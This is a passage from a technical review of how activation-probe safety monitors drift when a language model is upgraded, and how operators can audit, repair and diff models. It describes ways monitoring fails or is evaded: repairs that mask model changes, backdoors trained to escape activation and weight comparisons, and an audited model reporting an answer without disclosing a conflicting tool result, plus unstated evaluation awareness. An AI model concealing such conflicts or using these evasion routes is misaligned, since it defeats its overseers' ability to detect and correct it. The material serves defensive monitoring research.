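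The two phases also differ in what Shire and Kim predicted in advance. They recorded predictions in their own code repository, not in a public registry, before the relevant results existed. These predictions did not include how many monitors would fail closed or open. They chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first Phase 1 scores, and applied them to the 18 comparisons once they had all the scores. Their recorded predictions for Phase 2 were about what explained the changes.

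### Shift and spread

The worked example needed only two numbers to describe an upgrade, the change in the mean of the harmless scores and the change in their standard deviation. Shire and Kim's two-moment model tests whether this is enough for real upgrades. If the harmless scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the upgrade, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model turns each old score s into

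s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new values reach the old threshold. With μ₀ = 0, σ₀ = 1, μ₁ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 1.1, this is the change from the example, so an old score of 2 becomes 2.7 and triggers an alarm. The model doesn't assume a normal distribution, because it starts from the actual old scores and keeps their shape.

The registered test covered the nine Phase 2 upgrades at seven layer settings each, for a total of 63 cells. The model's predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cells, compared with 73.0% for a version that shifted the scores but left their spread unchanged. Shire and Kim had predicted that the full model would reach at least 80% and beat the shift-only version.

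These percentages are inflated because the alarm rate changed little in most cells. In 41 of the 63, it changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so predicting no change would have scored 65%. In the other 22, the full model's prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 17 cells, compared with nine for the shift alone. Phase 1 had many more large changes. Of the 120 cells where the rate moved, the full model was within that margin in 103, and the shift alone in 32. The change in spread clearly matters, probably because a 1% threshold is far out in the tail, where a slightly wider distribution contains many more scores.

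The statistical model can explain a change in the false-positive rate only after it happens, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from the upgraded language model's scores on the same prompts for which the rate is calculated.

#### When fine-tuning moves scores towards harm

Some fine-tuning data shifts the scores much more than other data. Shire and Kim used LoRA to fine-tune the Mistral base model for the same amount of training on each of three datasets: Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and two collections of safety training data. The safety data moved the false-positive rate 5.4 to 7.0 times further from its target than Alpaca did, measured by the average size of the error on a logarithmic scale. After 25 training steps, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the safety datasets.

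The direction of the movement explains much of this. At layer 12, the average harmless activation moved by 28.9 units with Alpaca and 51.2 with PKU-SafeRLHF. One unit is the standard deviation of a typical activation number. Both movements were nearly at right angles to the probe's weights, with cosines of −0.001 and 0.041. Multiplying each movement's length by its cosine gives the part that affects the score, about −0.04 for Alpaca and +2.1 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Training on safety data apparently pushed harmless prompts towards the side of the probe that indicates harm.

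As Shire and Kim had predicted, PKU-SafeRLHF did more damage than Alpaca. They had also predicted that the damage would grow with more training, but the error was largest after 25 steps for every dataset, not after 100 or 400. Each dataset had only one training run. The second safety dataset also contained some of the test prompts, so the comparison between Alpaca and PKU-SafeRLHF is more reliable than comparisons with that dataset.

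### Estimating the new alarm rate

An operator can use the same two numbers to check a monitor after an upgrade. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check requires the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold and access to the upgraded model. The operator runs the stored prompts through the new model, computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and compares them with the old values:

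G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

T is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the top line estimates the share of harmless prompts above the threshold after the upgrade, and the bottom line estimates the share before it. The check flags the upgrade if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, G is about 4.8% / 1% = 4.8, so the check flags it. (In the study, G is an average over five probes trained on different samples.)

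Unlike the two-moment model, the check treats the scores as normally distributed. It also estimates the rate from one set of prompts, while Shire and Kim measured the real change on another, so this was a fairer test of what an operator could learn. They ran it on 156 cells from Phase 1, each a single comparison at a single layer. A cell counted as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or at least halved, which was true of about 103 cells in an average division of the prompts. The table compares the check with three alternatives:

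| Test | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule (using Duan's criteria) | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The AUROC rule scored 0.019, against 0.918 for the check, partly because damage is defined by the alarm rate alone. Duan designed the criteria to find probes that had lost ranking accuracy, and they may do that well. But an operator who relied on them to keep the false-positive rate on target would have missed almost every failure.

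The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a general test of whether two sets of values come from the same distribution, found slightly more of the damage than Shire and Kim's check but also flagged almost half of the undamaged cells. It responds to any change in the scores, including changes far below the threshold that trigger no alarms. Shire and Kim had registered a prediction that it would raise more false alarms than their check. They had not registered a prediction of the check's own rates, 0.918 and 0.102, which come without margins of error.

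Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the check and needs no formula. But only about two of 200 stored prompts should exceed a 1% threshold, so one more raises the measured rate by half. The check uses the mean and spread of all 200 scores, and with that many prompts it ranked damaged cells above undamaged ones better than counting did. Shire and Kim had also registered this prediction.

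The check was least reliable on upgrades with few damaged or few undamaged cells. For Qwen2.5, it flagged an average of only 1.0 of the 3.2 damaged layers. For the upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it flagged two of the three undamaged layers.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the requests the monitor receives, because a threshold can perform very differently on other data. On the base models, Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

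Scores on harmless prompts don't show a change that affects only harmful prompts. In the worked example, if the harmful scores alone fell by 1, detection would drop from 57% to 20% while G stayed at exactly 1. The AUROC would fall from 0.96 to 0.86, so an AUROC test would catch the change. An operator who has kept labelled harmful prompts can also run them through the upgraded model and count how many still score above the threshold. If the detection rate or the false-positive rate has changed, resetting the threshold may be enough to restore the intended false-positive rate, but it can't recover a signal that the upgrade has weakened.

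## Repairing probes and auditing a model after an upgrade

An upgrade can make a monitor raise too many or too few alarms, rank cases less accurately, or both. Moving the threshold corrects the alarm rate but leaves the ranking unchanged. Mapping the new model's activations to the old model's, or training a new probe, can also restore ranking accuracy.

### Re-setting the threshold

The cheapest repair keeps the probe and replaces only its threshold:

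1. Run the stored harmless prompts through the upgraded model.
2. Score the new activations with the frozen probe.
3. Choose the lowest threshold that at most 1% of the scores reach.

With 1,000 prompts, the new threshold is normally the tenth-highest score. In the previous section's worked example, the upgrade gave harmless scores a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so the new threshold would be 0.5 + 2.326 × 1.1 ≈ 3.06, up from 2.326. The false-positive rate would fall from 4.8% back to 1%, and detection would fall from 80% back to its original 57%.

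Shire and Kim tested this repair on their nine Phase 1 comparisons. After the repair, the average false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.02 times its target, or 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh harmless prompts from the same datasets.

The repair doesn't always restore the old detection rate. In most comparisons, detection ended up close to or above its level before the upgrade. But for Mistral's upgrade from base to chat model, it fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the other. The chat model's harmful and harmless scores overlapped slightly more at the top of the range, which a new threshold can't fix.

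The harmless prompts must resemble those used to set the original threshold. An operator could use live traffic instead, which is always up to date, but its mix of harmful and harmless requests can change. Shire and Kim tested a method that chooses the new threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful, and the monitor flags 40% of it along with 1% of the harmless requests. It then flags about 1.4% of all traffic. If harmful requests rise to 5% of traffic and the monitor still flags only 1.4%, it can catch at most 28% of them, even with no false alarms. In the experiment, such a rise cut detection to between 20.5% and 22.9% on the seven upgrades tested with the main dataset.

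### Realigning the activations

Realignment leaves the probe and threshold alone and changes what the probe reads:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and save both activations for each prompt.
2. Fit a matrix A that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible, after subtracting each model's average activation.
3. Apply the map to every activation of the new model before the old probe scores it.

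The score becomes

s = w·[μ_old + A(h_new − μ_new)] + b

where μ_old and μ_new are the two averages. Because the map is linear, the operator can multiply it into the probe's weights once, so the repaired monitor costs no more to run.

A ridge map minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of A:

Σ‖A(h_new − μ_new) − (h_old − μ_old)‖² + λ‖A‖²

A Procrustes map minimises the same error without the penalty, but A can only rotate or reflect the activations, so it preserves their lengths and the angles between them. In the earlier two-number example, this map would undo the 60° rotation and raise the frozen probe's AUROC from 0.76 back to 0.92.

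Duan tried realignment in 216 cells. In 105 of them, the frozen probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111. The personal-data probes, which had deteriorated most, returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The probes got much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs so that the map matched activations from different prompts, which shows that the real maps had captured how the two models' activations correspond.

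The criterion for success was lenient. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would have passed at 0.71. Duan reports recoveries for personal data and harmfulness far above this minimum, but they don't show whether the old threshold still gave the intended alarm rate.

Shire and Kim tested that on 27 cases, made up of nine comparisons from each phase and nine LoRA fine-tunes. With a ridge map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With a Procrustes map, it missed by that much in 13. Without any repair, the rate had changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in six of the nine Phase 2 upgrades, so the ridge map made those six monitors worse.

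A map can preserve the ranking of the scores and still change their spread. If it shrank harmless scores by 10% around a mean of 0, a threshold of 2.326 would flag about 0.5% of harmless requests instead of 1%. Penalised regression tends to shrink its predictions this way, though the size and direction of the error depend on the upgrade.

The two studies are compatible because they dealt with different faults. Duan's damaged probes had lost ranking accuracy (AUROC), and realignment restored it. Shire and Kim's frozen probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before, so realignment could do little to improve them. An operator should therefore realign only if the AUROC has fallen, and then reset the threshold using the realigned scores.

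### Retraining on new labels

To train a new probe, the operator runs labelled examples through the upgraded model, fits new weights, chooses the layer on examples reserved for that purpose, and sets a threshold on separate harmless prompts. This doesn't require the new activations to correspond to the old ones. The new probe needs the same controls as the first, because it may have learned a different shortcut.

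Retraining recovered almost all of the lost AUROC in most of Duan's tests. When an upgrade has changed only the alarm rate, retraining has little lost AUROC to recover. In Shire and Kim's data, retraining changed the AUROC by a median of only 0.002.

The work needed to repair a probe after an upgrade depends on what the probe predicts. For a probe that detects harmful requests, the operator can reuse the old labels and only needs new activations, because a request for help with a poison is harmful whichever model receives it. For a self-evaluation probe, the right labels can change with the model, so the operator must collect the new model's answers and grade them.

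### When the architecture changes

Duan's maps require both versions to have the same architecture and tokenizer, so that layer 16 in one corresponds to layer 16 in the other. Layers don't correspond this way across model families, and the activations may not contain the same number of values.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested whether a Procrustes map can still carry a probe from an old model to a new one. The study used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which gave 30 pairs of old and new model. For each pair, Alpman and Altun ran 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset through both models and fitted the map to activations from about 60% of the way through each (around layer 22 of 36, or layer 29 of 48).

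They compared each transferred probe with one trained on the new model, counting only performance above chance:

share retained = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (new model's own AUROC − 0.5)

For unsafe requests in XSTest, the AUROCs were 0.970 and 0.976, so the transferred probe retained about 99%. In the first 12 combinations, difference-of-means probes retained 94% to 99.5% on the three tasks where the label depends only on the prompt, and 86% on judging whether statements are true. In the 18 combinations involving Llama or OLMo, they retained 87% to 99% on the same four tasks.

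Ridge maps reproduced the old activations more closely than Procrustes did but transferred the probes less well. Across the four tasks, Procrustes reached a median AUROC of 0.88, while the more flexible ridge maps reached 0.81 to 0.85. A ridge map shrinks the directions in which the fitting text varies little, because errors in those directions add little to the total error. But the probe relies on some of them. On mathematics problems, they accounted for about 40% of the squared weights of a probe trained on the new model. Fitting the maps to 20,000 sentences instead of 600 didn't remove the difference.

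Transfer worked less well when the label depended on the model's own behaviour. In one task, the probe had to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with a user's bias. A logistic-regression probe trained on the new model had an AUROC of 0.82, while a transferred one had 0.62. The gap was smaller for difference-of-means probes, at 0.78 against 0.71. Transfer did worse partly because the old and new models changed their answers on different prompts, so even a perfect copy of the old probe would have predicted the old model's behaviour.

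A transferred probe's threshold needs just as much care. When Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts, the transferred probe flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. When they set it on other safe prompts from XSTest, the rate fell to about 5%, and the probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for a probe trained on the new model.

They recommend retraining the probe if the original labelled texts are still available. A transferred probe did about as well as one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model, depending on the task, so transfer mainly helps when an operator has almost no usable labels. This could happen if privacy rules prevented the operator from keeping the original texts.

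#### A correctness probe that failed to transfer

The most relevant evidence for self-evaluation uses another method. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations for a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

angle to anchor i = arccos[g·aᵢ / (‖g‖‖aᵢ‖)]

Here g joins the activations from all the model's layers into one vector, and aᵢ is the same kind of vector for anchor i. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 angles, whatever its width or depth. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore be used on another's without a fitted map.

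One of their probes used the first 128 tokens of a mathematics solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. When transferred among four models from different families, it reached an AUROC of 0.780, about the same as probes trained directly on each new model (0.779). On a fifth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe scored 0.524, close to guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached about 0.785, so the model did have a readable correctness signal that the transferred probe couldn't use. Probes that predicted the right option on multiple-choice trivia did transfer well to GPT-OSS-20B.

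Bakker and Louizos also found that their probes withstood LoRA and QLoRA updates better than standard probes. But when Alpman and Altun compared the two ways of moving a probe between families, Procrustes had a median AUROC of 0.820 across their four tasks, against 0.712 for the kind of probe Bakker and Louizos used. With either method, an operator still needs labels from the new model. An operator who moved a correctness probe to GPT-OSS would have discovered the failure only by grading some of the model's solutions.

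### How a repair can hide a change in the model

Repairing a probe makes its readings on the new model look more like the old ones, so it can remove the first sign that the model itself has changed. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model treat ordinary medical questions as dangerous. Harmless requests score higher on the probe, alarms triple, and the operator resets the threshold. The alarm rate returns to 1%, but the model may still be refusing to help patients.

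Realignment can hide more, because it is meant to make new activations resemble old ones. Suppose the old model registered doubt about its answers on tax law, and the upgraded model answers the same questions just as badly but without doubt. If the prompts used to fit the map include many tax law questions, the map can learn to add the missing doubt whenever it detects the topic. The old probe would then indicate a self-evaluation that the new model no longer makes. Retraining has a similar weakness, since a new probe may learn to detect hard questions even if the model has stopped evaluating its answers.

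A probe can also need no repair even though the model's behaviour has changed. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a version of OLMo 2 7B that learned, during preference training, to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. In Shire and Kim's tests on what appears to be the same training step, the harm probe's false-positive rate rose by only 5%, and its AUROC didn't change. The probe probably still recognised harmful requests, but an operator who checked only its scores would have missed the change in how the model responded to them.

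An operator should therefore save the frozen monitor's readings before repairing it, and compare the two models' behaviour as well as their scores.

### An audit in seven steps

Each step in the following audit responds to a finding from the research described so far, but no study has tested the whole sequence.

#### 1. Store reference data before the upgrade

The operator needs the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, not just their scores, because getting new scores requires running the prompts through the new model. Realignment also requires the old model's activations on a set of unlabelled prompts, or the old weights to recompute them.

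The rest of the record should include labelled harmful prompts, questions with answer keys, the old model's replies to both, and the results of any causal tests. It should also note the probe's layer, token position and threshold, along with the tokenizer and chat template. The operator must protect all stored reference data from tampering, because every later check and repair relies on it.

#### 2. Check the tokenizer, template and layers

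Next, the operator feeds the same conversations to both versions and compares the resulting tokens. In three of Shire and Kim's nine Phase 2 upgrades, the model's input changed along with its weights. Llama 3.1 chat added a default block of system text, Qwen2.5 chat changed the wording of its default system text, and OLMo 2 moved from raw text to a chat template. Mistral's chat model changed its tokenizer between v0.2 and v0.3, so Shire and Kim left that upgrade out of their main results.

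Running the new model with the old system text can show how much of a shift comes from the template. The operator should also confirm that the probe still reads the intended token and that the layer count and activation size are unchanged. If either of these last two has changed, the operator should use the methods for a new architecture on the old probe.

#### 3. Score the harmless prompts

The operator now runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model and counts how many exceed the old threshold. If there are few prompts, the operator can supplement the count with the estimated-rate check from the previous section.

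If each of n prompts independently has a chance p of raising an alarm, the expected number of alarms is np and its standard error is √(np(1 − p)). At a rate of 1%, this gives:

| Harmless prompts | Expected alarms | Standard error | Range of measured rates in about 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | About 3 | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| 5,000 | 50 | About 7 | 0.7% to 1.3% |

Thirteen alarms in 1,000 prompts are no evidence of a change, but 20 would be about three standard errors above the expected number. The same 1.3% alarm rate would be suspicious with 5,000 prompts, where it amounts to 65 alarms.

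The same uncertainty affects a repaired threshold. If an operator resets the threshold on 1,000 prompts, exactly ten of them will normally reach it, but the true false-positive rate could easily be 0.4% or 1.6%. On a million harmless requests, those rates would produce 4,000 or 16,000 false alarms. The operator needs a separate set of prompts to check the threshold, because counting alarms on the prompts used to set it can't reveal this error.

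An audit should separately count false positives on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. After the upgrade from Qwen2 chat to Qwen2.5 chat, the frozen probe's false-positive rate barely changed on Shire and Kim's main test, but the probe flagged 2.4 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts as before.

#### 4. Test labelled cases

The operator should then run the labelled harmful prompts through the new model and measure the AUROC and the detection rate at the old threshold. If a probe catches 80% of 400 harmful prompts, the standard error is two percentage points, so a fall to 70% is unlikely to be sampling noise.

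It also helps to separate the results by type of harm. If fraud makes up 5% of the test set and fraud detection falls from 80% to 40%, the overall detection rate drops by only two percentage points.

For a self-evaluation probe, the new model must answer the questions again, and the operator must grade the new answers. Comparing the new model's answers and refusals with the old model's shows whether behaviour has changed, even if the probe's scores haven't.

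#### 5. Choose a repair

| Result for the frozen probe | Repair |
|---|---|
| AUROC unchanged, alarm rate off target | Re-set the threshold |
| AUROC lower, same architecture | Realign the activations, or retrain if labels are available, then re-set the threshold |
| AUROC lower on the model's own answers | Retrain on newly graded answers, then set a threshold |
| AUROC still low after retraining | Stop relying on the probe, and use another monitor, such as one that reads the text |

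After any repair, the operator should repeat steps 3 and 4 on prompts that played no part in it.

#### 6. Repeat the causal test

A repaired self-evaluation probe may read a signal that the upgraded model no longer uses. Du and colleagues found that interventions on the chat model still worked with the base model's truth direction but mostly failed with its refusal direction.

They also copied activations for true and false statements between the two models. Copying from the base model into the post-trained one almost always had the expected effect on the verdict, while copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable but also develops new ones. A map back to the old model might miss the new ones.

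The operator should repeat the original interventions on the upgraded model, using the same kinds of cases and random changes of the same size as a control. In the original Gemma, restoring the line break after the answer recovered 74% of the model's lost ability to detect errors. If the same experiment on an upgraded Gemma recovered only 10%, while a probe at the line break still predicted the verdict, the model might have stopped relying on that position. The operator would need to try other tokens and layers before concluding that the check is gone.

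#### 7. Have people review the changes

Reviewers should look first at cases where the old and new monitors disagree or where the model has switched between refusing and answering. They should also read a random sample of unflagged cases to find what the monitors missed. Automated labels aren't a substitute for this reading, since software that searches for standard phrases can mistake a reworded refusal for an answer. Reviewers can also miss changes that don't show up in the sampled replies, though model diffing may detect some of these changes.

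### When each step can run

Steps 2 and 3, and the parts of step 4 that use existing labels or answer keys, can run automatically before the operator switches traffic to the new model. They mostly involve running a few thousand prompts through the model. Resetting a threshold and fitting a realignment map are also quick enough to automate, provided the system stops the switch when a repaired monitor fails its tests on separate data. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning and suggests quick spot checks after quantization.

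Once the new model is live, the operator can keep tracking the alarm rate and sending random samples to reviewers. A change in the alarm rate might come from the users rather than the model. Rerunning the stored prompts can help separate these two causes, because the prompts stay fixed.

Grading new answers without an answer key, repeating causal tests and reviewing cases by hand can take days or weeks. An operator who can't wait that long could keep the old model available and run a text monitor alongside the repaired probe until the work is done.

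## Finding internal changes that existing probes miss

A harm probe can pass every test after an upgrade that led the model to flatter its users, because nobody trained the probe to detect flattery. Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what changed. Some of its methods don't require researchers to name the change in advance, though each of these misses some kinds of change.

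### Average activation differences

The simplest method runs both versions on the same text and subtracts the old activations from the new ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried it on 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a game of hiding a secret word. They ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through each pair of models and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens, at the middle layer:

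δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

They then converted δ into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens and records the tokens it produces. They also steered the fine-tuned model with δ while it answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top Patchscope tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke, the steered model recommended high-growth stocks.

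An AI agent that had these results and could ask both models up to five questions identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples shared a subject, so a model could lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues undid the change along δ, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing equal amounts of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, and the agents' average grades were then no higher than the grade for roughly identifying the subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Since most upgrades to commercial models involve broad training, finding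 nothing in δ is weak evidence that nothing important has changed.

An average can also hide changes that depend on the input. If an upgrade raises an activation by 1 on half of the texts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, δ is zero. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, may not affect ordinary text at all. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted several backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters and compared ways of finding them. *Diff Mining* (2026), which lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model favours in its output, at first did as well as any other method. But when training also penalised the model for behaving differently on prompts without the trigger, both output and activation comparisons largely failed to detect the backdoor.

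Comparing the weights still worked. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten tokens from the best weight-based method included a word that revealed the backdoor. But reordering a layer's hidden units hid the backdoor from weight comparisons, and no method worked against both kinds of evasion.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder tries to separate the many changes that an average blends together. It extends the sparse autoencoder described earlier by learning one dictionary of features for both models. For each pair of activations from the same text, it computes a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and reconstructs both activations from it:

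h_old ≈ W_old z and h_new ≈ W_new z

Every feature therefore has one vector in the old model and another in the new one. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain how to compare the lengths of these vectors:

R = ‖d_old‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

If a feature's vector has length 0.1 in the old model and 0.9 in the new one, R is 0.1, so the feature belongs almost entirely to the new model. A value near 0.5 means both models share the feature. Researchers then read the texts on which a new feature is strongest, and steer the model with it to see whether it affects behaviour.

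Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and training rewards accurate reconstruction, so features shared by both models crowd out rare new ones. Kassem and colleagues reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a penalty for failing to predict the activation difference, h_new − h_old, from that part alone. They also included replies written by each model, because differences in behaviour should be clearest there.

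Their version found features that affected the trained behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models they tested. An earlier design succeeded on six, and crosscoders with fixed limits on active features succeeded on four or five. In models that had become more broadly harmful because they were trained on bad advice, one new feature raised or lowered the amount of harmful advice, and another controlled refusal. A harm probe, which judges only the request, might have missed both changes.

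As a control, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every difference feature had an R within 0.01 of 0.5, so the method produced no false positives. But all ten fine-tuned models had narrow training and at most 9 billion parameters. In the model with a subtly trained preference for cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. Each comparison also requires training a new crosscoder on about 200 million tokens.

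Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained them on 100 million pairs of matching tokens from models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The method could help a company that replaces its model with one from another family, since subtracting one model's activations from the other's would be meaningless.

### Movement along known directions

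Researchers who know which traits they are worried about can measure those directly. A persona vector is a direction in activation space associated with a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. Minder and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues on how such directions can be used to control a model's traits during fine-tuning. To look for a change after an upgrade, an operator can run the same prompts through both versions and measure how far the average activation has moved along the persona vector v:

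shift = v·(μ_new − μ_old) / ‖v‖

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation moves by (1.0, 0.5), the shift along v is 1.0. If the average moves by (0.8, −0.6) instead, the shift along v is zero, even though the activations have moved a similar distance. A set of persona vectors therefore detects only changes in the traits it covers.

An old vector may remain usable for a long time. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Vectors from early in pre-training still steered the finished chat model, although the directions kept changing for a while before settling. Successful steering shows that a direction still affects behaviour, but it doesn't establish how much more flattery to expect from a shift of 1.0 along that direction.

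#### Scoring refusal with fixed prompts

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, use a similar idea to estimate whether a checkpoint has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. For each layer of an official chat model, they compute a direction by taking the difference between the average activations on 11 harmful and 11 safe prompts, measured at the last input token. They then run a related checkpoint on the harmful prompts and on 11 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests. The checkpoint's refusal alignment score is the average cosine similarity between its activations and the official model's directions over a chosen range of layers.

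The fall in this average, compared with the official model, determines the score. Dividing it by the typical fall in models known to comply with at least 80% of harmful requests, and correcting for the model family, gives x:

RAS = 100 / (1 + exp[5(x − 0.75)])

The official model has x = 0 and a score of 98. A checkpoint with x = 1 scores 22.

Huang and colleagues tested each model on a separate set of harmful requests and compared its RAS with the share it did not comply with. Across 18 variants of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the correlation was 0.93, and RAS ranked 127 of 153 pairs of models correctly. For the six Gemma variants alone, the 95% interval for the rank correlation ran from 0 to 1, so RAS may not rank closely related checkpoints reliably.

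Some models also departed from the trend. One Gemma variant was less aligned with the refusal direction than the official model but complied with only 8% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for the official model. A Llama variant made for role-play had a much higher RAS than its behaviour justified. RAS also doesn't distinguish recognising harm from deciding to refuse. The score is relative, so the official model gets 98 however often it complies with harmful requests.

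The main advantage of RAS is speed. If the results needed for calibration already existed, scoring five checkpoints was 3 to 80 times faster than generating and grading their replies. An operator with many checkpoints could use RAS to decide which ones to test first.

### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders let researchers read a description of an activation without first choosing a trait or training a probe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built them from two language models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short text. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction, so the text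 must carry much of the information in the activation.

This objective does not require readable text. Both models start as copies of the model under study. When the researchers skipped an initial stage of training on summaries written by Claude, the verbaliser produced nonsense. With that stage, the finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

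Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began. These references appeared before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in its original language.

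In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had worked out in advance, not on the tool. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. The graphs also showed an answer computed in advance, which influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

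In the audit, the researchers also looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't state. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations met the criterion, and both were about designing evaluations.

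These readings can't be checked directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect evaluation awareness. Steering the model towards a direction associated with being tested raised the measured rate, and steering away lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same in all 11 evaluations they rewrote. These tests support using the rate to compare conditions, but not treating it as the probability that the model recognises a test. In an evaluation about blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

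#### Where the descriptions go wrong

The verbaliser often invents details. For example, when it was given a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Its claims about the general theme were more often correct than its claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Since the verbaliser is a language model, it could also infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. It writes about 500 tokens per activation, so it is far too slow for live monitoring. Its best use is to suggest explanations that researchers can test by other means, as they did in the audit.

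Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the method to the difference in activations between two versions of a model. For most of the models tested, the verbaliser named the secret word that fine-tuning had taught the model to hide, given only that difference. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to generate any text. An autoencoder trained on the original model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, performing noticeably worse only for the largest of four models. But the method was worse than the best diffing methods at detecting models that training on bad advice had made broadly harmful.

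### When the information stays but its use changes

An upgrade can also change how the model uses the information a probe reads, while leaving that information in place. In the earlier-mentioned comparison of six base models with their post-trained versions, Laubrock asked each model whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

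The study measures performance with d′, here computed from the AUROC, so a negative value means that a judge tends to rank the texts backwards. Probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats (AUROC about 0.83), 2.66 on the newspaper segments (about 0.97) and 3.70 on the summaries (above 0.99). The models' own answers were mostly close to guessing and sometimes clearly worse than guessing. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average, although the effect varied a lot between models and types of text. Classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes, so the models failed to use fairly simple information.

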